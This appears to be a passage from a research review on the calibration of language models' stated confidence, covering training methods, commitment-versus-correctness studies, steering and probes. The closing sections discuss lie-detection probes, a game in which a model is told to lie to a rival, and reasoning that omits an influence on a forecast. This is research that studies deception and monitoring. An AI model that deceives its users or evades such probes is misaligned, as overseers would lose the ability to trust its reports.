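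| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was trained on mathematics instead, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.39 to 0.10, while accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.7%. On five other datasets, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.25 and accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.9%. RLCR works as calibration training, but an error of 0.25 on unfamiliar material is still large.

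Whether the model learned to detect its own uncertainty is less clear. On HotpotQA, it could have relied on the prompt, since any reader can notice that a relevant paragraph is missing. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, the classifier reached a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, close to RLCR's figures. On the other datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.58, while RLCR's stayed at 0.68. The RLCR model may have used internal information that the classifier lacked, and the researchers list shared representations as a possible reason. They also suggest that the written analysis of uncertainty helped, or that the model learned more robustly because it had to adjust its confidence as its answers improved. Because the two systems learned by different methods and judged different answers, comparing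 them cannot show whether the RLCR model used internal information.

The written analysis accounts for part of the result. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. They also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. These sums stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was overconfident in answers that could not all be right. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) later trained a model to list several candidates, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. When only one answer can be right, their reward requires the numbers to sum to at most 1.

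### Scoring every possible number at once

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model answers, they look at the probability πᵢ it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. They then train it to minimise the average Brier loss over all of them:

Σ πᵢ (z − i/100)²

This loss is lowest in expectation when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The trainer needs only the answer key, not a target such as 60%. Earlier work did need a target. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its average accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. This is much the same as teaching the topic rule directly. Other studies from 2022 and 2023 mainly compared ways of asking existing models how sure they were.

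Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. The table's figures for other datasets are averages over four sets of trivia, reasoning and mathematics questions.

| Model | HotpotQA calibration error, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

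Models trained to give their confidence as a percentage also ranked right answers above wrong ones when asked for "high", "medium" or "low", almost as well as with percentages. So they had learned more than which digits to print, but a model that judges difficulty from the question would pass this test too.

### Lower numbers or better-informed ones?

Because untrained models are so overconfident, trainers can greatly reduce calibration error just by teaching them to state lower confidence. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) illustrates the problem. Its method has the model state two confidences, one in the answer (a) and one in the reasoning (r), and subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward. The penalty is proportional to (a − r)² if the answer is right and to r² if it is wrong.

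The added terms mean that the best answer confidence is no longer p. If both penalties have a weight of 1, setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives

a = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

A model with a 90% chance of being right should then report 83%, and one with a 50% chance should report 40%. Other positive weights change these amounts, but the best report is still below the model's actual chance of being right whenever the outcome is uncertain.

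Lee and Lee trained on mathematics problems and compared RL-ARC with their own run of RLCR.

| Model | Training | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 41.2% | 0.54 | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
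| Qwen3 8B | None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

On unfamiliar questions, RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5's calibration error by two thirds. The model gave lower confidence scores, but AUROC, which measures how well those scores separate right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, calibration error fell slightly further, to 0.15, and AUROC returned to 0.53. Training that simply lowered the model's confidence scores would produce this pattern. The result for Qwen3 is more encouraging, because AUROC also rose slightly.

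Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3 8B with the RLCR reward, which is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Across five sets of factual questions pooled together, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Calibration was worse on individual datasets. The trained model got 28% right on one set and 68% on another, but its average stated confidence works out at about 44% on the first and 48% on the second. It was overconfident on the harder set and underconfident on the easier one, and pooling the questions let these errors offset each other. The model had not learned even the equivalent of the topic rule very well.

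Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it, so using the marker raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The averages imply that 82% of wrong answers and 36% of right ones carried the marker after training, compared with 46% and 3% before. The model marked far more of its errors, but the gap between the two rates grew only from 43 to 46 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a final answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%. Since the grader read only that line, finishing more answers could explain the whole gain in accuracy.

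Such reports are coarse partly because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries. Wang and colleagues show that, when a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, the gradient for each value is its current probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand responses, the gradient for "30%" is multiplied by one thousandth, even when 30% would be the best report. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss is also scaled by each value's current probability, although every update includes all the values.

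When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Lee and Lee used the same model and reward, and AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Their training problems and prompts differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so how well a model trained with RLCR learns to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones seems to depend on details of the set-up.

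### Agreement among repeated answers as a target

Trainers can also take a confidence target from the model's own behaviour by using self-consistency, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question. If a model asked when a treaty was signed answers 1494 in nine samples out of ten, a trainer can teach it to say "90%". That label describes the model even if 1494 is the wrong year, so it is closer to a self-report than a label based on the answer key. This method also takes more compute, because the trainer has to sample many answers to every question.

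Agreement among samples is a weaker guide to whether the answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence on 100 trivia questions, using two models from different families. Agreement with three extra samples predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, while the confidence stated with the answer reached 0.96 and 0.94. All the samples agreed on four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are small, but they show why a trainer must choose between rewarding agreement and rewarding correctness. A model trained on agreement should state high confidence in errors it makes consistently, which would accurately report its behavior but mislead the user.

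Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with SaySelf, an agreement-based method. SaySelf reduced Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.34, while ConfTuner reduced it to 0.04. The comparison favours ConfTuner because calibration error depends on whether answers match the answer key, which is also what ConfTuner trains on.

Some methods count how many samples are correct instead of how many agree, so they need an answer key. Wang and colleagues do this to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which keeps the average target at 60%. They then draw equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises stating low confidence as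 well as high. They train it to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses, but to state the target confidence in all of them. Starting from this model improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how training can fail when few of the confidence targets are low. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set targets from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, and nearly all of these had high targets. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules,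 this result counted as a failure and meant the study should stop.

Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so practice with the format alone did not produce the improvement. The new model also did better than the entropy of the original model's output (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability), which scored 0.701, but worse than a probe on a middle layer of the original model, which scored 0.837.

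The rescued model reported essentially two confidence levels. It gave 5% on 494 questions and got 22.3% of them right, and it gave 95% on 498 and got 77.1% right. This follows from the training data, in which Gemma had answered 85% of the questions correctly either every time or never. Accuracy was again about 7.5 percentage points below the original model's, so training had changed the model's answers as well as its confidence reports. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

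Cacioli acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features of questions it always or never gets right. The shuffled control does not rule this out, because shuffling the targets breaks their link to surface features as well as to internal states. A better control would be to train a different model on Gemma's targets and test whether it predicts Gemma's success as well as Gemma does. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that it might.

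## Which internal signal does stated confidence follow?

A model's stated confidence may depend on a different internal state from the one it describes. "I am 90% sure" describes the model's estimate of how likely 1494 is to be right, but the number could depend on another state that usually accompanies that estimate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested one candidate, the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

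In Kumaran's experiments, a model first answers a question. In a separate call it sees its answer and rates how likely it is to be correct, either with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. Later the model sees the question and answer again and chooses whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Nothing in the earlier prompts mentions this choice. Kumaran then measures how well the rating predicts each outcome, using the same questions for both:

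decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means the rating predicts whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. For comparison, Kumaran computed the same gap for the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, after using separate questions to rescale that probability to match the model's success rate. The main tests used four models that answered without written reasoning, on factual questions with four options (SimpleQA) and harder science questions with ten (MMLU-Pro).

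| Model | Questions | Gap, labels | Gap, 0–100 | Gap, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
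| Qwen3 235B | MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

On the factual questions, Gemma 4's labels separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. They separated the answers it would keep from those it would withhold with an AUROC of 0.80. The token probabilities had small or negative gaps in six of the eight cases. We can learn little from Gemma 4's results on MMLU-Pro, because it answered "100" more than 98% of the time.

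The prompt for the later choice warned that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained. Four models that reason in writing also had positive gaps in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities are a poor comparison for these models because the models have often settled on an answer before they write it.

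### Would an honest estimate of correctness look the same?

A positive gap does not prove that the rating follows commitment. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it reports each one exactly, and it abstains whenever the chance is below one half. Its reports predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 5/6, or about 0.83, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong three times in ten. The gap is +0.17, close to Kumaran's average of +0.16 over all 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format.

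Kumaran recognises this rival account, on which the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. To test it, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts the rating from the token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the rating. Kumaran argues that the remainder should predict nothing if the rating contains only evidence about the answer plus noise, but should predict abstention and not correctness if the rating also contains a separate commitment component.

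The remainder of the label ratings predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which fits the commitment account. The effect varied a lot in strength. On the factual questions, Gemma 4's labels kept about 90% of their above-chance power to predict abstention, while GPT-4o's kept only 17%.

This result depends on where the noise enters, so it does not settle the question. The model that is internally 95% sure of its answers about treaties but gets only 60% of them right will state 95% and keep those answers. Its error affects both the rating and the decision, so the error remains after the subtraction and predicts abstention, although it carries no information about correctness. The analysis therefore shows that the rating and the decision share something beyond the evidence in the token probabilities. This could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken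 estimate of the chance of being right. If it is the estimate, "95% sure" accurately reports the state it names. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.

Kumaran also fitted probes to Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model saw the choice to keep or withhold it. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with 0.66. At the end of the question, before any answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Much of the decision signal therefore appears only after the model has answered. The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence for the commitment account than it looks, because the model's activations could in principle predict its own decision perfectly, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have.

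Kumaran tested whether the state affects the decision by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs. To find the direction, Kumaran subtracted the average activations on the 100 lowest-rated answers from those on the 100 highest-rated, then removed the part that lay along the matching direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. So activity that accompanies high ratings, and that token probability does not account for, can influence whether the model keeps its answer. However, Kumaran tested the effect of steering on the decision and not on the rating, so the experiment does not show that the rating depends on this state. It also covers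 only one model, because in Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

### Confidence computed with the answer and retrieved later

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that ratings depend on an internal state. Its experiments were mainly on Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after an answer can't depend on a later request for a confidence rating. If those activations control the rating, the model must have computed something like confidence while processing the answer.

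The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into the run for a question with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings did not shift the rating this way, so inserting activations from another question was not enough to cause the effect.

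They also stopped particular positions in the text from drawing on others. With a short prompt, preventing the final position from drawing on the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Preventing it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. Preventing the line break from drawing on the answer had its effect in earlier layers. This order suggests that the model gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked. The same position mattered in Qwen2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

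The swaps show grounding, since changing the internal state changed the report in the matching direction. The route from state to report also runs inside the network, which meets Lindsey's criterion of internality. It is not the only route, because blocking it left most ratings unchanged. The swaps also do not identify what the stored state represents. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The extra information in the activations could be a better assessment of the answer, a readiness to commit to it, or some of each.

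### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked separately for internal signals of accuracy and of stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used one prompt that asked only for an answer, one that asked only for a confidence rating, and one that asked for both. A linear probe on activations from the answer-only prompt predicted how often the model would answer each question correctly over 50 attempts, explaining up to 55% of the variation. Another probe, on activations from the rating-only prompt, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

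The directions these probes used were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5, the cosine between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a faithful report but fails to use it.

The angle alone is weak support for that conclusion. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per layer, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so nearly perpendicular directions are expected by default. Perpendicular directions can also carry correlated signals, just as height and weight lie on perpendicular axes of a chart even though taller people tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions and found them nearly as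 far apart as random sets, but that comparison also measures only angles. The poor match between stated confidence and accuracy is better evidence that the model isn't using the information. However, the accuracy probe reads activations from before the model answers, so it may be detecting how hard a question looks.

The prompt made a large difference. Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting average activations on low-confidence cases from those on high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine similarity between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, they put the rating first in the joint prompt and took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written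 any reasoning, so the reversal must have come from the request to do both tasks.

The researchers propose a correction that uses a probe to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, then steers the rating by the amount that should bring it to that estimate. They tested it on mathematics problems.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary rating | Calibration error, steered rating |
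|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This gives users better numbers, but the information comes from the probe, and steering makes the model repeat it. Someone with access to the activations could read the probe directly. The correction does not show that a model can learn to use the same signal without this help.

### Mechanisms that favour high confidence

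Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that raise confidence in wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the transcript with the right one, left everything else the same, and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. For example, an answer of 1529 would become 1494.

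They then focused on cases where this replacement sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced the connections responsible. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

In the selected cases, the models were more confident in their own wrong answers than in the correct ones. The connections may therefore respond to whether an answer is the one the model would give, which is close to Kumaran's idea of commitment, and may not be specific to exaggerated confidence.

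Steering these components reduced Llama's calibration error on one dataset from 0.570 to as low as 0.020, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that stated 20% confidence in every answer and got 20% right would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so strong steering may have removed most of the useful differences between confidence ratings. Weaker steering gave a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, which suggests it preserved more of these differences.

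A model could also be overconfident because it expresses certainty by default and nothing overrides that default. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B on short stories, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. Some stories ruled out two boxes and others only one. When the evidence left the answer open, the model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could write "is" or "might be", in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

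The researchers broke the model's computation into many small features and looked for those that pushed it towards certain or uncertain wording. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, while doing the same to the certainty features changed nothing. They infer that the model is assertive by default and expresses uncertainty only when a small group of features overrides that default.

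Tripling the activity of the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the errors in wording and 30 of the 82 errors in abstention, but only 1 of the 241 errors in numeric scores. So in this model, an internal signal that controls "might" and "I don't know" has almost no influence on the number. The numeric prompt may partly explain this, since a model could give a 5 because it is certain that the story leaves the matter open. But a trainer who checked the wording and assumed that the number followed the same internal state would have been wrong.

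### Do models use confidence to decide whether to answer?

Models can have a working confidence signal despite these faults in their ratings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence on 1,000 factual questions, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. In GPT-4o, confidence based on token probability affected abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other features they tested. The model abstained on 57% of questions and answered the rest with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 63.7% on the whole set.

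The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they found the steering direction by contrasting questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded the probability of abstaining, so it was partly a direction for abstaining. Their measure of changed confidence also included the probability of the abstention option, so it came close to restating the outcome. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that the signal is confidence in the answer.

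In an experiment that avoids this problem, researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Adding the confidence measured beforehand to their statistical model of abstention more than doubled the variation it explained. GPT-4o did not apply the threshold literally. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

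Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), even after accounting for token probability. Yet it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Together with the swaps at the line break, this makes it unlikely that the ratings merely imitate how confident people write. The ratings share information with the process that determines what the model does, although that information is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

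### What calibration training might change

All of these experiments used models as their developers released them, with no further training on a calibration reward. Such a reward could change which internal state the stated confidence follows. Suppose a model states a confidence of p + d, where p is its chance of being right and d is a shift due to commitment that carries no information about correctness. The shift adds d² to the expected Brier loss, so training to lower that loss favors removing the shift and keeping whatever predicts correctness.

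The available evidence suggests that rewarding calibration does not always make stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues tracked three reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC for correctness also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Calibration could have improved because ratings became lower overall, even if they still followed the model's commitment to its answer.

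Guo and colleagues examined the internals of a Llama 3 8B model they had trained with a calibration reward. Before training, the late layers favoured high confidence digits for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they shifted the stated confidence towards low digits for many wrong answers. The output changed mainly at the confidence digits, and the activations overall stayed similar to the original model's. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened an existing confidence signal. Their comparisons do not establish whether that signal was an estimate of correctness or a readiness to commit to an answer.

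Repeating Kumaran's two-stage test before and after calibration training would help separate these possibilities. If training made the rating follow evidence about the answer, the rating's AUROC for correctness should rise, and the part of the rating unrelated to token probability should become worse at predicting abstention. If training only lowered the ratings, neither AUROC should change much, since AUROC depends only on how the ratings rank the answers.

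Success on this test could make the rating less useful for predicting what a model will do. If training removes commitment from the rating but not from the decision, a model could state 60% and still act as it did when it stated 95%. Kumaran suggests training the internal state after the answer, which seems to feed both the rating and the decision, so that both track correctness better.

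## Do probes show what a model knows, and can they serve as the reward?

Instead of asking a model how sure it is, a trainer can fit a probe to its activations and read off a number. For a yes-or-no label, the standard linear probe computes

p = σ(θ · h + b)

As in the earlier formula, h holds the activations at one layer. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2.2 gives about 90%. To fit the probe, researchers leave the model unchanged and choose the weights θ and the constant b to minimise the average of

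−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)

over examples with labels z. This is another proper scoring rule, so the best p is the chance that z = 1 given the activations.

What p means therefore depends on where z comes from. For a confidence probe, researchers usually have the model answer many questions and set z to 1 when the answer matches the key. For a lie probe, they often tell the model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others, and take z from the instruction. Neither label measures an internal state. A trainer who replaces the words "90% sure" with a probe fitted to the answer key gets a better view by looking inside the model, but the proxy is still whether 1494 is correct.

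### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth should obey logic, and that few other features would. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word, and then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for each question is

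(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 50% would make this term zero, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, these probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, adjusted to balance the two answers, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The method seemed to have found something the model represented but did not output.

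Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, or whether a linear probe could express it, so they also ran experiments.

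In one experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned to separate the two words perfectly. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. This is close to the human simulator from the vault example, because a representation of what somebody believes can be as consistent as one of what is true.

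### Forecasts with the same ranking and better numbers

Training a probe on labelled examples keeps it from picking up an irrelevant distinction, such as whether a prompt contains "banana" or "shed". In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would prove right, using the eventual outcomes as labels. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an open model further trained to predict news events from a set of retrieved articles. It writes out its reasoning, an answer and a probability. They repeated the test on two general-purpose models from the GLM family.

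| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

In the first row, the probe and the words separate right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, and the probe wins only on calibration. Forecasts that the model stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. A trainer could correct this with a lookup table that turns 93% into 70% and 75% into 44%, without any access to activations. Such a table would leave the AUROC unchanged as long as it preserved the order of the numbers. So this row gives little reason to think that the network held information about its forecasts that its words left out. The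 words were about as informative, on a distorted scale. (The two signals might still rank individual forecasts differently, which equal AUROCs cannot rule out.)

The GLM rows are better evidence. Some of the reasoning used by these probes already contained an answer or a probability, so Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases. The probe's lead in AUROC was then 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose interval included zero. At least one model's activations therefore contained usable information about its forecasts that its stated confidence did not convey.

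They found something similar in mathematics. On competition problems, a probe on Qwen3 8B reached an AUROC of 0.894, while the model's own token probabilities reached 0.752. After calibration training, the figures rose to 0.929 and 0.865. The training seems to have brought more of the information into the output, though not all of it.

These results don't show that the probes read the model's own uncertainty, because a probe trained to predict correctness can use anything that correlates with it. For the forecaster, one obvious correlate is whether the retrieved articles contained the answer. The forecaster was right on 86–94% of questions when they did and on 26–33% when they did not. A probe that detected helpful articles would therefore predict success well without detecting any sense of certainty. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned,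 already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The model may have settled on its forecast early, or the probes may have detected helpful articles.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time and reran the forecaster. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a lie detector on this basis, which seems too strong because the stated probability had changed too, and only the explanation failed to reflect the missing article. Still, the probe registered an influence that the explanation left out, which could be useful to an auditor.

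### Knowledge about the question or about the model

If a confidence probe mostly detects how hard a question is, a probe on another model's activations should predict whether the model answers correctly almost as well as a probe on its own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They fitted one probe to predict whether Qwen would answer a question correctly from Qwen's activations at the end of the question, and others to predict the same thing from different models' activations on that question.

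On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage, partly because the models either both succeed or both fail on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe on the model's own activations did better by about 5% on factual questions but still had no advantage on mathematical ones.

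This selection probably exaggerates the gap. When one model is right and the other is wrong, any signal in the other model's activations that predicts its own success must predict the wrong result for the model being tested. Yet if the activations held information only about the question, neither model's activations should have had a consistent advantage, so the result on factual questions is some evidence of privileged access. The test is also narrow, because the probes read the activations before the model had answered. The Gemma 3 experiments described earlier suggest that a model gathers much of the information behind its confidence rating while it processes the answer.

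### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

A probe is most valuable where nobody can supply the label, because a trainer who had the label could use it directly. The probe therefore has to work on material unlike the examples used to fit it. Researchers have tested this hardest in lie detection.

EleutherAI, an open research group, entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026 and afterwards tested five of its linear probes on 28 datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets, but also gave honest statements higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

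When a probe ranks the truth backwards, it can look as if the model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes another possible cause. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe fitted only to ally conversations could have learned either one, and more ally data would not show which. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the required answer will rank the truth backwards.

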